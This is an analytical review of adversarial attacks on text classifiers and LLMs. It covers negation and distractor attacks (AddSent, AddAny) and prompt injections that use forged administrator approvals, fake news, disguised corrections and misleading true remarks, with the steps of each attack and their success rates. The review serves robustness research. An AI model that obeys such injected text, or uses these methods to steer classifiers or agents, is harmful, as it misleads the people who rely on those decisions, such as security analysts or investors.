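Some small LLMs now handle simple negation very well. *Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could use a statement such as "John did not visit PlaceA" to label a claim such as "John visited PlaceA" as true, false or impossible to determine. Qwen3-8B was nearly perfect with one statement. With three statements, only one of them relevant, it scored 98.9% and Phi-4 Mini scored 89.4%.

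Three of the seven models that Doan and colleagues tried scored above 85% on every test. The other four scored below 60% when the statement and the claim described different events. The test sentences are much plainer than most real documents, but the best results show that an LLM classifier can recognize a reversed meaning.

Results on more natural text are mixed. *Reasoning Beyond Labels* (2025) reversed the sentiment of informal messages, some of which mixed languages, mostly by changing emotional words, phrases, tone or emoji. Mid-sized and open models did much worse on the reversed messages. Some of the errors may come from the edits themselves, since human raters scored them only 0.79 out of 1 on average for how clearly the sentiment had changed. A language model judge scored them 0.98.

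Fine-tuned encoders can learn one form of negation and still handle negation poorly elsewhere. *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (Tan and Blanco, 2026) reports accuracies above 99% on several negation-focused inference tests for encoders trained on similar examples. But on CondaQA, a set of questions about passages that contain negation, the larger version of BERT scored 46.8% after fine-tuning. CondaQA groups questions about the original passage with questions about edited versions, and the model got every question right in only 2.2% of groups.

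Tan and Blanco then gave BERT extra training in predicting whether the next sentence of a Wikipedia article would contain a negation, which raised its accuracy to 50.1% at best. Training on negation inside a word, as in "unable" or "careless", helped more than training on separate words such as "not". *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that the accuracy of LLMs also differed dramatically depending on whether the same negation was a prefix or the word "not". An attacker could try both forms and keep whichever one the classifier gets wrong.

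A model can also respond to "not" internally and still give the wrong answer. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested how six open models complete positive and negative sentences. The models preferred the right completion for 92% to 97% of the positive sentences but only 45% to 58% of the negative ones. For example, they might complete "An animal that cannot fly is a" with "bird". Adding the negation shifted the model's preference towards the right answer in at least 95% of cases, but often by too little to change which answer came first.

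Zhou and colleagues traced much of the problem to later layers, which favoured words commonly associated with the negated term. Preventing those layers from using most of the earlier words in the sentence raised accuracy on negative sentences to 64–69%. An antonym or negation can therefore lower a classifier's probability for the old label without changing the predicted label, especially if the rest of the document still supports the old one.

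Recent commercial models can fail in a similar way. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" after they had answered the normal version correctly. GPT-5.6 Luna changed its answer in only 48.0% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 60.3%. In the remaining cases, they repeated the original answer, such as "Madrid". The open models tested were more likely to repeat an answer when they had been more confident in it.

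These questions are odd, and a model may treat "not" as a mistake. The negation was also in the question, whereas someone attacking an LLM classifier can normally change only the document. The results show that recent models sometimes ignore a negation, but they do not measure how often an antonym attack on a classifier would succeed.

Nobody appears to have published a test of Chen and colleagues' antonym attack on the leading LLMs of 2026. Qwen3-8B's near-perfect scores suggest that the attack would succeed less often against a good current model reading short, plain statements than the 57% it achieved against BERT. There is no comparable evidence for longer documents, where the reversed word is one among many unchanged ones.

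## Adding an irrelevant sentence that resembles the answer

An attacker can also add a sentence to a document without changing the existing words. If the sentence doesn't affect the right answer, a careful reader will ignore it, but a model that relies on matching words may not. Jia and Liang built AddSent, the best-known attack of this kind, to test systems that answer questions about Wikipedia paragraphs.

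The questions came from SQuAD, a collection of 107,785 questions in which every answer is a stretch of words from an accompanying paragraph. The system has to choose where the answer starts and ends. This resembles choosing a label, except that the possible answers differ for every paragraph.

### How AddSent writes a distractor

AddSent uses antonyms in the sentence it adds, not in the original document. Jia and Liang illustrate its four steps with the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

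1. Alter the question. A program replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms from WordNet, and names and numbers with close neighbours in the GloVe embeddings. Here "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign". If no word changes, the attack gives up on this question.
2. Invent an answer of the same type as the real one. Jia and Liang defined 26 types, such as people and places, and chose one fake answer for each. The fake answer here is "Central Park".
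3. Turn the altered question and the fake answer into a statement, using about 50 hand-written rules. The result is "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Have people correct it. Five paid workers each edit the sentence, and three others reject versions that are ungrammatical or that conflict with the right answer.

AddSent tries each approved version at the end of the paragraph and keeps the one that produces the model's worst answer, which takes at most five queries. A variant called AddOneSent picks an approved version at random, so it needs no access to the model.

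AddAny does not require the added text to make sense. It starts with ten random common words and goes through the positions in random order. At each position it tries 20 other common words and every word of the question, and keeps whichever lowers the model's expected score the most. For a ten-word question, each pass takes about 300 queries. If three passes fail, AddAny adds four more random sequences and continues for three more passes, so a difficult case can take around 5,000 queries. AddAny also needs the model's probabilities. AddCommon works the same way but does not add the question's words to the candidates.

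### What the distractors did in 2017

Jia and Liang scored answers by F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. Precision P is the share of the words in the system's answer that are also in the right answer, and recall R is the share of the words in the right answer that the system found. Then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If the right answer is "John Elway" and the system answers "Broncos quarterback John Elway", precision is 0.5, recall is 1 and F1 is about 0.67. An answer that shares no words with the right one scores 0. Published F1 scores are averages over all the questions, multiplied by 100.

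Across sixteen published models, AddSent reduced the average F1 from 75.4 to 36.4. AddOneSent reduced it to about 47 without querying the models. Jia and Liang ran all four attacks on only four models.

| Attack | Added text | Access to the model | Average F1, four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 75.7 |
| AddOneSent | one approved sentence, chosen at random | none | 43.4 |
| AddSent | the most damaging approved sentence | a few answers | 31.3 |
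| AddCommon | ten common words | thousands of queries, with probabilities | 46.1 |
| AddAny | ten words, many from the question | thousands of queries, with probabilities | 6.7 |

People did much better than the models. Their F1 was 92.6 on the original paragraphs, 89.2 with AddOneSent and 79.5 with AddSent. The AddSent figure exaggerates the effect on people because it counts the worst result from up to five versions of a paragraph, each shown to a different group. An ordinary mistake by any group therefore lowers the score. Only 27.3% of people's wrong answers under AddSent came from the added sentence, compared with 96.6% of the models'.

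Jia and Liang manually checked 100 cases in which AddSent had fooled one of the models, and found only one where the added sentence could count as an answer to the question. In that case, the attack had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic", which hardly changes the meaning. The doubts about synonym attacks on reviews therefore do not apply to AddSent, whose success depends much less on how well a program measures similarity.

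AddAny's word sequences did the most damage, but mainly to the model used in the search that produced them. Sequences aimed at one model cut its F1 to 7.6 but left another's at 57.1. With AddSent, the two scores were 27.3 and 40.3. An attacker who cannot query the target would therefore do better with a sensible sentence, as in AddSent, than with an AddAny sequence.

### Oversensitive or overstable?

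AddSent is a meaning-preserving attack, which suggests that the model is oversensitive, but Jia and Liang call the weakness overstability. The two terms apply to different comparisons. Adding the distractor to the paragraph changes the model's answer but not the right answer, so the model is oversensitive. The other comparison is between the distractor and a sentence that really would answer the question, such as "The ABC division of Central Park handles domestic television distribution." Changing two words turns that sentence into the distractor, which is irrelevant to the question. The model is overstable because it treats both sentences as answers.

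Both descriptions are correct, but Jia and Liang's is a better guide to fixing the weakness. A developer who saw only oversensitivity might train the model to ignore the last sentence of a paragraph. The model would then pass AddSent without having learned to distinguish a sentence that answers the question from one that only resembles an answer, and it would miss any real answer in the last sentence.

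Overstability explains AddSent better than it explains the other attacks. AddAny adds gibberish, which has no altered meaning for the model to miss, although the words taken from the question may still draw the model's prediction toward it. AddCommon is not designed to use words from the question, yet it reduced F1 by almost 30 points, so some of the damage must come from oversensitivity to noise.

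Other evidence supports the word-matching explanation for AddSent. The attack failed more often when the question was short, since changing one word of a short question may leave few words that the question and the distractor share. It also failed more often when the paragraph repeated a phrase from the question exactly, which gave the models a better match than the distractor.

### Why training on distractors failed at first

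Jia and Liang retrained one model, BiDAF, on paragraphs with AddSent's uncorrected sentences at the end. Its F1 under AddSent rose from 34.8 to 70.4, close to its 75.1 on unaltered paragraphs. They then tested it on a variant, AddSentMod, which puts the distractor at the beginning of the paragraph and uses a different list of fake answers. The retrained model scored 39.2, hardly better than the 34.3 without retraining.

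Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, traced the failure to two shortcuts in the training data. Without understanding the question, the model could learn to ignore the last sentence, which was always the distractor, and to never choose the fake answers, which came from a short fixed list.

Their method, AddSentDiverse, removes both by inserting the distractor at a random place in the paragraph and drawing the fake answer at random from all the SQuAD training answers of the same type. They trained a stronger model than BiDAF on three datasets, the second and third of which had distractors in 20% of their examples. The table gives F1 on normal paragraphs and on four versions of the attack.

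| Training data | No distractor | At the end (AddSent) | At the start | Random place | At the start, new fake answers (AddSentMod) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD only | 84.7 | 42.5 | 41.5 | 40.5 | 42.0 |
| With AddSent | 83.8 | 79.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 46.9 |
| With AddSentDiverse | 83.5 | 77.0 | 77.5 | 76.0 | 77.1 |

The distractor's position mattered more than the fake answers. When Wang and Bansal varied the position but kept the fixed list of answers, the model lost only about four points on AddSentMod. Training with the distractor always at the start reversed the problem. The model then scored an F1 of 79.8 when the test distractor was at the start and 60.2 when it was at the end.

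Wang and Bansal also told the model which words in the question had synonyms or antonyms in the paragraph. This raised F1 under AddSent from 77.0 to 78.9 for the model trained with AddSentDiverse, but only from 42.5 to 44.6 for the original model. The model could use the information only after training on examples in which an antonym mattered. All the test distractors were still made by AddSent's method of altering the question, so the results do not show how the retrained model would handle an irrelevant sentence built in another way.

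### Choosing among fixed options

Multiple-choice reading comprehension is closer to classification, because the model picks from a short list. In *Benchmarking Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2021) adapted AddSent to a test with four options per question. They made two altered versions of each question, attached one of the wrong options to each, and inserted both statements at random places in the passage. The passage therefore contained wrong options next to words from the question.

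The accuracy of the larger version of BERT fell from 68.5% to 25.5%, about the same as guessing. ALBERT, a later variant of BERT, fell only from 86.0% to 69.2%. People answered 89.8% of a sample correctly, and Si and colleagues attribute their errors to ordinary misreadings. Training on the altered passages was again unreliable, because the models largely learned quirks of the attack.

The better models in this comparison lost less, so AddSent may do less damage to current LLMs, but published tests of it don't seem to include models from 2025 or 2026. Newer studies use other kinds of irrelevant text, mostly on reasoning problems.

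### Irrelevant text and large language models

The first widely cited test on LLMs used school arithmetic. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) took 100 problems and added one irrelevant sentence at a time, such as the age of a character's father. They tested Codex and GPT-3.5, both long superseded. Of the problems the models could solve without the extra sentence, they solved no more than 18% consistently under every kind of addition. This measure is strict because one wrong answer among many versions counts as failure, and it does not show how likely a particular sentence is to cause an error. Telling the models they could ignore irrelevant information helped.

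Recent models still make such errors. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), Akimitsu gave 38 LLMs 60 graduate economics problems, with and without a passage that looked relevant but was not needed. The passages added a median of 37 words to problems of about 226 words. Each model answered every version five times. Accuracy was 58.7% on the original problems and about 12.3 percentage points lower with the irrelevant passage. It fell for every model except Claude Sonnet 4, which improved by only 0.2 points.

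Models that reason before answering lost about as much accuracy as models that do not. Asking for an explanation raised accuracy by about six points, but the added passage still lowered it by the same amount. The repeated design makes it unlikely that the effect is due to chance. The main uncertainty is whether every passage left the correct answer unchanged. Outsiders cannot readily check this because Akimitsu shares the problems only on request, to keep them out of training data.

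In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) searched for sentences that would cause errors when added to any maths problem. They developed the sentences on DeepSeek V3 and tested three of them on the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. R1's error rate rose from 1.5% to 4.5%, counting a problem as an error if any of the three led to a wrong answer. In the separate results for each sentence, the much-publicised trivia about sleeping cats does not appear to have increased R1's errors. The most effective addition for R1 suggested a possible wrong answer, so it was a hint rather than a distractor. The additions also often made responses longer, even when the answer stayed right. In 28% of cases, R1's response was more than one and a half times its normal length.

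### Does the distractor have to resemble the question?

In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) compared how three kinds of added text affected seven reasoning models: a random document, an unrelated chat, and text that an LLM wrote to resemble the question without helping to answer it. The table gives four of the models' scores on BBQ, one of the eleven datasets, which consists of multiple-choice questions that test for social bias.

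| Model | Nothing added | Random document | Unrelated chat | Text resembling the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.0 | 90.0 | 84.0 | 60.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.0 | 92.0 | 91.0 | 67.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 93.0 | 87.0 | 85.0 | 33.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 93.0 | 85.0 | 88.0 | 74.4 |

In their discussion, Lee and colleagues say random text caused the drops to 60.5 and 33.7, but their table lists both scores under the text that resembles the question. Resemblance made far less difference on graduate-level science questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on these fell from 84.4 to 72.0 with either kind of unrelated text and to 69.8 with the resembling text. For gpt-oss-120b, the unrelated chat lowered the score most.

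*Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) isolates the effect of resemblance more cleanly, in a small retrieval test that keeps the number of distractors at 50 and varies how many could be confused with the target. Accuracy was 100% with none, 67% with one and 33% with two. Each figure comes from only 15 trials, but the drop is too large to be noise alone. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026), however, finds that sentences placed before a factual question suppress the right answer whether or not their topic is close to the question's. The researchers normally chose the most damaging sentence for each question, and the damage was smaller when they chose at random. A distractor therefore doesn't have to resemble the question, but resemblance often makes it more effective.

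Adding more distractors causes more errors for some models and tasks. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025) reports that errors on maths problems increase with the number of distractors, and do so faster when the solution needs more steps. But on logic problems that need four steps, *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) finds that most open models remain stable with 32 irrelevant rules. Several, including Qwen3.5-9B, got everything right with 128. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-14B fell to 65% accuracy with 64, so training a model to reason did not reliably protect it here either.

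### Irrelevant text in classification

In *Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?*, Khan and T (2026) tested Laya, a public classifier built on an encoder related to BERT. Laya takes a question, a list of options and a text, and gives each option a probability. Khan and T added unrelated text before, around or after each of 177 short texts from five tasks, including sentiment, urgency and topic.

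They also trained two more versions of Laya, one on short texts and one on a mixture that included texts placed inside office notices. Each cell gives accuracy with 0, 100 and 800 tokens added.

| Added text | Laya as released | Trained on short texts | Trained with long texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office notices | 79% / 61% / 52% | 95% / 62% / 55% | 94% / 77% / 76% |
| Encyclopedia sentences | 79% / 65% / 57% | 95% / 67% / 62% | 94% / 77% / 80% |
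| Texts from the other tasks | 79% / 48% / 42% | 95% / 64% / 44% | 94% / 61% / 44% |

Training with long texts helped against office notices and against encyclopedia sentences, which the model had not seen in training. It did not protect against 800 tokens of text from the other tasks, which resembled text the model might have to classify. As with AddSent, training on one kind of distractor did not guarantee resistance to another.

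Nobody optimised these additions to fool the model, so a determined attacker might need less text. However, most of the originals were only 20 to 60 tokens long, and even the smallest addition was longer than they were. LLMs wrote and labelled the originals, and Khan and T assume that the label still applies after the addition. A reader might reasonably disagree when a message has one urgent sentence among 800 tokens of routine messages.

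The position of the added text also affected accuracy. In 1,800-token documents, the released model, set to read everything, scored 60.5% when the original text came first and 38.4% when 100 tokens of office notices came before it. By default, Laya reads at most 512 tokens, including the question and options, and drops the rest without warning. When the additions pushed the original text past that limit, accuracy fell to 26.4%, about the same as guessing. The model's average confidence was 0.57 whether or not it had read the original text, so a system that sends only low-confidence answers to a person would not catch the problem.

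## Adding a sentence that asserts, instructs or qualifies

An attacker can also add a sentence that gives the model a reason to change its answer, or orders it to. The sentence might make a false claim, instruct the model, mention the label the attacker wants, or state something true but misleading. Each kind of sentence raises the question of whether a careful reader would be right to change the answer too.

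### When a careful reader should change the answer

Suppose a classifier labels boiler inspection notes "safe" or "unsafe". One note reads "The pressure valve stuck in two of ten tests", and its true label is "unsafe". The table gives four invented additions to this note.

| Kind of addition | Example | Should a careful reader change the label? |
|---|---|---|
| False claim | "A technician replaced the valve the next day." | Yes, if the note is all they have |
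| Instruction | An order to the model to answer "safe" | No |
| Mention of the label | "The Safe Homes leaflet is beside the boiler." | No |
| True remark | "The valve worked in eight of ten tests." | No, because this follows from the note |

The false claim changes the note's true label, so a classifier that switches to "safe" has classified the edited note correctly, although the boiler is still dangerous. This is falsification, as in the earlier bank letter example. The other three additions leave the true label at "unsafe", so they count as meaning-preserving attacks if they change the classifier's output. An added instruction to the model is also called a prompt injection.

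Real attacks often mix these kinds. For example, a sentence might mention the label while making a false claim, such as that a senior inspector has already marked the boiler "safe". It is reasonable to believe this claim if only the inspector's office can edit the note, but the reader should check it if the boiler's owner could have written it.

### Instructions and the name of the label

An instruction to choose a label normally has to name that label. In *Antares-Smaug*, Khan and P (2026) tried to find out whether such an attack works because of the instruction or because of the name. They attacked Laya, the public classifier that Khan and T had tested with irrelevant text.

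Khan and P applied 81 kinds of edit to 566 items, each with 3 to 12 options. Language models wrote and labelled the items. Each item had one wrong option as the target, and an attack succeeded if the attacked model gave that option the highest probability. The success rates cover only items that the model had labelled correctly before the attack.

The table compares the released model with a version that Khan and P fine-tuned on 2,818 examples, 109 of which contained a sentence meant to steer the label. Before any attack, the released model got 74.7% of the items right and the fine-tuned one got 87.1%.

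| Added text | Released model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| An unrelated word | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| An instruction that names no label | 5.2% | 2.0% |
| The name of the wanted label, alone | 22.2% | 7.1% |
| A statement that the answer is not the wanted label | 31.9% | 3.4% |
| A passing mention of the wanted label | 40.4% | 13.8% |
| An instruction to choose the wanted label (average of five) | 49.6% | 24.1% |
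| A claim that someone has confirmed the wanted label (average of five) | 62.5% | 37.5% |

Khan and P conclude that the attack works because the added sentence names a label. The 5.2% result for an instruction that names no label is weak evidence for this, because such an instruction doesn't specify which wrong option the attacker wants. The negated mention is much stronger evidence, because a sentence that rules out a label gives no reason to choose it, yet the released model chose that label on almost a third of the items.

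The form of the sentence still matters. Khan and P write that a passing mention works as well as a command on the released model, but their figures are 40.4% for the mention, 49.6% for the average command and 66.0% for the best one. The fine-tuned model seems to handle negation, since it followed only 3.4% of the negated sentences, but it still followed about a quarter of the instructions.

Other results show that Laya does more than match words. Pasting the description of the option the attacker wanted into the text, without the option's name, succeeded on 25.1% of items for the released model and 16.6% for the fine-tuned one. Repeating an injected sentence eight times lowered its success rate from 51% to 44% and from 30% to 18%. The sentence worked best at the end of the text and worst at the beginning.

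Average rates understate what a persistent attacker could do. The most effective single addition, a short piece of computer-readable text that imitated a finished answer, succeeded on 85.6% of items for the released model and 60.6% for the fine-tuned one. Khan and P calculated that an attacker who could try 34 prepared edits on each item and keep the best would succeed on 94% of items for the released model and 87% for the fine-tuned one. The average success rates for a single edit were 40% and 23%, respectively.

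The edits that worked best on the released model also tended to work best on the fine-tuned one, with a rank correlation of 0.95. Sentences developed on the released model would therefore probably work on a company's private version too.

The model's confidence would not reveal the attack either. When a newly worded instruction succeeded, the median probability of the wrong label was 0.85 for the released model and 0.97 for the fine-tuned one.

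Each option has a short description in which a developer can explain when to choose it. Adding an instruction there succeeded only about 2% of the time, so the description is a poor place for an attack, and perhaps also for a developer's rule. Inserting an invisible character, the zero-width space, after every character was far more effective. It turned 72% of the fine-tuned model's right answers into wrong ones, although any wrong label counted as a success.

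### Lower rates on other models

Laya's weakness may not be typical. Khan and P cite two tests of Jev, a similar kind of model hosted by its provider. In one, an injected sentence made Jev give the attacker's chosen answer in 1.8% of cases. In the other, an added opinion changed 12.1% of decisions, and the strongest injected command changed 10.1%.

These rates are not directly comparable with Laya's, because the 1.8% comes from a test built around attacks on software agents and the 12.1% counts any change in decision. But the choice of test alone is unlikely to explain the gap between 2% to 12% and 50% or more. The Laya results are best read as a warning about one model and an explanation of how its errors arise.

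General-purpose LLMs can resist a plain instruction and still accept a false claim of authority. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini as an assistant to security analysts. Companies log the traffic that reaches their servers, and an intruder writes part of the entry for each request they send, such as the web address or the browser name. The intruder can therefore inject a sentence into the same entry as the evidence of the attack.

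Pandey and Bhujang generated synthetic log entries and injected text into 120 malicious ones. With a simple prompt and no defence, an order to ignore earlier instructions and label the entry benign never succeeded. When the text was instead written as if by a security administrator who had approved the entry, GPT-4o-mini labelled 68% of the malicious entries benign. A fake end to the log followed by a fake verdict succeeded on 17%.

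The order and the forged administrator's message both named the label and told the model to choose it, so naming the label cannot explain the difference between 0% and 68%. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that safety training has taught the model to reject the order's well-known wording. The forged message also gave a reason for the label, which might make the message look like ordinary information. A careful analyst would still reject it, because an administrator would not leave a decision in a field that the intruder controls.

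### False claims that a model has reason to believe

A model that acts on false information may be following its instructions correctly. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, tested this with a GPT-4o-mini agent that decides whether to buy, sell or hold a stock. The agent receives the latest prices, technical indicators and news, with instructions to use the news as evidence.

Wang and Saxena added either invented financial information or instructions meant to override the agent's rules. They tested 15 US stocks, repeated each attack ten times, and counted any change in the action or the number of shares as a success. Without an attack, the agent made the same decision in all 150 repeat runs, so random variation cannot explain the results.

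Adding invented information changed 61.7% of decisions, and adding instructions changed 13.8%. The rate for invented information ranged from 50.7% for vague claims about market sentiment to 79.1% for specific events. Every decision on all 15 stocks changed when the added sentence was a false report that the company's chief executive had been arrested, or that its finance chief had resigned after admitting that revenue figures were inflated.

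The two averages do not cleanly separate information from instructions. One group of "information" attacks also instructed the agent to base its decision on only a few selected indicators. One group of instruction attacks tried to misuse the agent's tools, although the agent had none. Leaving out the tool attacks raises the rate for instructions to 16.2%, which is still far below the rate for invented information.

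An investor who learned that a chief executive had been arrested might well sell, or cancel a planned purchase. In these cases the agent read the report correctly, but was wrong to trust it without verification. Wang and Saxena argue that no check of the text alone can tell an invented report from a real one of the same form. The agent would need to know where the report came from, or find independent confirmation.

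Some of the agent's behaviour was consistent with careful reading. When Wang and Saxena gave the agent a report about one company for a decision about another, the report changed only 7% of decisions on average, mostly when the two companies were in related industries.

In other cases, the agent gave too much weight to how credible a report looked. The report of the arrest cited a source and used urgent wording, and removing either one reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 0%. People also trust a report more when it cites a source, but an attacker can invent the source as easily as the event. Wang and Saxena conclude that the agent responds to signs of credibility rather than to evidence it can verify. They tested this in only five runs on one stock, which is too few to show how often such details decide the outcome.

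Some models can respond very differently to a text depending on what they are told about its source. In the main experiment, GPT-4o-mini often acted on the added text even though a marker identified it as adversarial. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ignored all of the 12 strongest event reports on three stocks when they carried the same kind of marker. When the same reports appeared as ordinary headlines at the start of the news, they changed 46% of its decisions. The text's position also changed, so the marker may not account for the whole difference.

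Stronger models were still vulnerable. On five stocks, five selected attacks changed 65% of GPT-4o-mini's decisions, 44% of GPT-4o's and 45% of GPT-5's. One attack added a fake panel of technical indicators, which the agent could compare with the real ones in its input. This attack changed none of GPT-4o's decisions but 60% of GPT-5's. GPT-5's decisions also vary more between runs, so some of these changes may be due to chance.

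Less dramatic falsehoods may have less effect. In *AutoRedTrader*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) changed details such as figures, causes and tone in real Bitcoin news while keeping the text close to the original. Their attack changed 26.67% of an agent's decisions, even though 69% of the news the agent retrieved was fake. The attack also altered the agent's prompt to encourage biases such as overconfidence, so the altered news alone might have changed fewer decisions.

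### Instructions disguised as corrections

Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026), in *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, tested attacks on LLMs that prepare industrial documents. Most of their six tasks involved extracting information into a fixed format, but two also required choosing a label, either a hazard class for a chemical or a customs code for a shipment. They ran 3,000 attacks on five models.

Attempts to falsify information succeeded in 74% to 97% of trials, depending on the task, while attempts to override the original instructions succeeded in 36% to 58%. The difference was large for the commercial models. GPT-4o accepted every falsification but followed only 30% of the overrides. A Claude Sonnet model, listed as version 4.6 in one part of the paper and 5 in another, accepted 45% of the falsifications and followed none of the overrides.

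These results resemble those for the trading agent, but the false claims in these attacks were also instructions. Watson and colleagues explain that the model was told that some information was wrong and needed changing. Their results show that models are more likely to follow an instruction that looks like a routine correction than one that openly replaces their task. A human clerk might also accept a correction on a supplier's own data sheet, though probably not one that reduced the price of an order to one cent.

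Half the attacks put the text in the source document, and half put it at the end of the prompt, which an outside supplier normally couldn't access. Overrides succeeded in 37% of trials when the text was in the document and 58% when it was in the prompt. The 37% figure is more relevant to an attacker who can only submit a file.

The automatic scoring may also have inflated some rates, because it searched each output for text that would indicate a successful attack. Claude sometimes described an attack in a note while refusing to carry it out. In one case, Claude reported that it had ignored an attempt to change a price to $0.01 and had used the real price. A simple search for the false price could count that note as a success.

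### A true remark that misleads

The one-relation attack tries to change a model's answer using only information that the document supports. In *The One-Pixel of Reasoning*, Hu, Sun and colleagues (2026) designed it to weaken a single step in the model's reasoning. They call such a step a warrant, meaning an unstated reason why a piece of evidence supports a conclusion.

Hu and colleagues give the example of code that inserts log entries into a web page without making them safe to display. An attacker could hide a malicious script in a log entry, so the right answer is "vulnerable". GPT-5.6 Luna gave this answer with a confidence of 0.93. The researchers then added a note that the code never writes past the end of a certain block of memory. The note was true but irrelevant to the unsafe display of log entries. Luna changed its answer to "safe", with a confidence of 0.98.

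The attack has five steps:

1. An attacking model reads the question and document, and lists the inferences that connect the evidence to possible conclusions.
2. It scores each inference and chooses one that matters to the answer and looks open to doubt.
3. It writes up to ten sentences that qualify this inference using information from the document, without stating the wrong answer.
4. A program checks the sentences for unfamiliar names, numbers or code.
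5. The attacker either tries the sentences on the target one at a time until the answer changes, or lets the attacking model choose one without querying the target.

The score in step 2 is

S = L × (0.5U + 0.5D)

L is 1 if the answer depends on the inference and 0.4 otherwise. D is higher when the document gives the inference weak support or contains reasons to doubt it. U measures the attacking model's uncertainty about the answer and is the same for every inference in a document.

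A simplified calculation shows why weakening one inference can be enough. Suppose the right label leads a rival label by a score of γ, and one inference contributes d to that lead. If a true sentence can weaken the inference by at most a fraction η, it can reverse the answer only if

η × d > γ

For example, if the inference contributes 1.0 and a sentence removes 70% of that contribution, the lead falls by 0.7. This is enough for the rival label to win if the lead was 0.6, but not if it was 0.9. The calculation assumes that the contributions are additive and that the sentence affects only one of them. Real models may not work this way, but the example shows why close decisions are the easiest to reverse.

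### How often the one-relation attack works

Hu and colleagues used 1,000 medical abstracts, each with a question to answer "yes", "no" or "maybe", and 1,000 pieces of code to label as vulnerable or safe. They tested eight commercial models and ten open ones, counting only answers that were right before the attack. Luna wrote the added sentences. The final column averages the results of the two commercial and eight open models for which they list success rates without queries.

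| Models | Task | Accuracy before | Success, first sentence | Success, up to ten tries | Success, no queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial | Medical | 71.4% | 18.6% | 57.8% | 31.7% |
| Commercial | Code | 64.0% | 24.1% | 51.9% | 26.3% |
| Open | Medical | 64.9% | 25.8% | 66.8% | 38.8% |
| Open | Code | 54.4% | 60.4% | 93.1% | 63.6% |

Averaged over the two tasks, the attack succeeded within ten tries on 54.9% of the inputs that the commercial models had answered correctly and 80.0% of those that the open models had. Each try adds only one sentence, but these rates count a success on any of up to ten tries, so they don't measure the effect of a typical sentence.

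The 93.1% for open models on code is especially hard to interpret. Half the code was vulnerable, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time, and these models averaged only 54.4%. Many of their right answers may have been lucky. A model that guessed afresh each time would be wrong at least once in ten tries 99.9% of the time. Not every model near 50% is guessing in this way, but several of the open models did use random sampling. The medical results and those for the commercial models are better evidence.

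Training a model to reason did not reliably protect it. In the medical test, all five reasoning models were easier to mislead than comparable ordinary ones. Phi-4-mini's accuracy rose from 57.9% to 66.3% with reasoning training, but so did the attack's success rate, from 58.2% to 80.5%. On code, the DeepSeek reasoning models were easier to mislead than their ordinary counterparts, while the Phi reasoning models were somewhat harder. The models in each pair had different training histories, so reasoning may not be the cause.

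Discussion among models did not help either. Hu and colleagues set up teams of three models that all saw the misleading sentence. Half the teams started with the right answer, and 23.7% of these switched to a wrong one after debate. Only 4.7% of the teams that started with a wrong answer corrected it. Overall, the share of wrong answers rose from 50.0% to 59.5%.

### What a neutral sentence does

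Any added sentence, misleading or not, might change a model's answer. Hu and colleagues tested this on 100 abstracts and 100 pieces of code, with Luna as both attacker and target and up to three tries per item. They compared the attack with two controls, one that qualified an inference irrelevant to the answer and one that neutrally restated the evidence the attack would have targeted.

The reported differences imply success rates of about 46% for the attack, 24% for the irrelevant qualification and 19.5% for the neutral restatement. The neutral restatement, which was not meant to mislead, succeeded more than two-fifths as often as the attack. Some of its successes may be ordinary variation between runs, and others may occur because a repeated fact receives extra attention.

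The attack still did much better than either control, so its content matters. Its 26.5-percentage-point advantage over the neutral sentence is a fairer estimate of the effect of misleading content than the full 46%. The main experiment allowed ten tries, which gives neutral sentences more chances to change an answer too, so its successes should not all be attributed to clever reasoning by the attacker.

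### Whether some of the answers ought to change

Hu and colleagues argue that adding a sentence that follows from the document should not change a careful reader's answer, because the sentence contains no new information. This argument is sound for a reader who considers everything in the document and weighs it correctly.

It is less convincing for some of the medical questions. Suppose an abstract reports that a treatment worked, but only in a trial of 20 patients, and the dataset's answer is "yes". An added sentence stressing the trial's small size contains no new fact, but a reader who had given the size too little weight could reasonably change their answer to "maybe". The experiment would count this as a successful attack, though the reader might have corrected an earlier mistake or disagreed with the dataset about a close case.

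Readers can also draw information from how the added sentence is presented. In the code test, it came in an analyst's note, so a reader might reasonably infer that the analyst considered it relevant to the security decision and give it more weight. The log display example is still a clear error, because safe memory use does not make an unsafe web page safe.

Some of the added sentences may have been false. Luna also checked whether the document supported the sentences that had fooled it, and found 11.9% unsupported in the medical test and 4.2% in the code test. The true rates could be higher or lower because Luna was judging its own output. If a sentence adds something false, the argument that the answer should stay the same no longer applies.

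### Misleading summaries without a wrong label

An injected sentence can also affect a summary, where a model can go wrong in more ways than when it chooses a label. A classifier must choose one of its permitted labels, so anyone who knows the true label can see the error. A model writing a summary chooses what to include and how strongly to put it, so it can mislead the reader by leaving out an attempted break-in or describing it as routine, without stating that the event was harmless.

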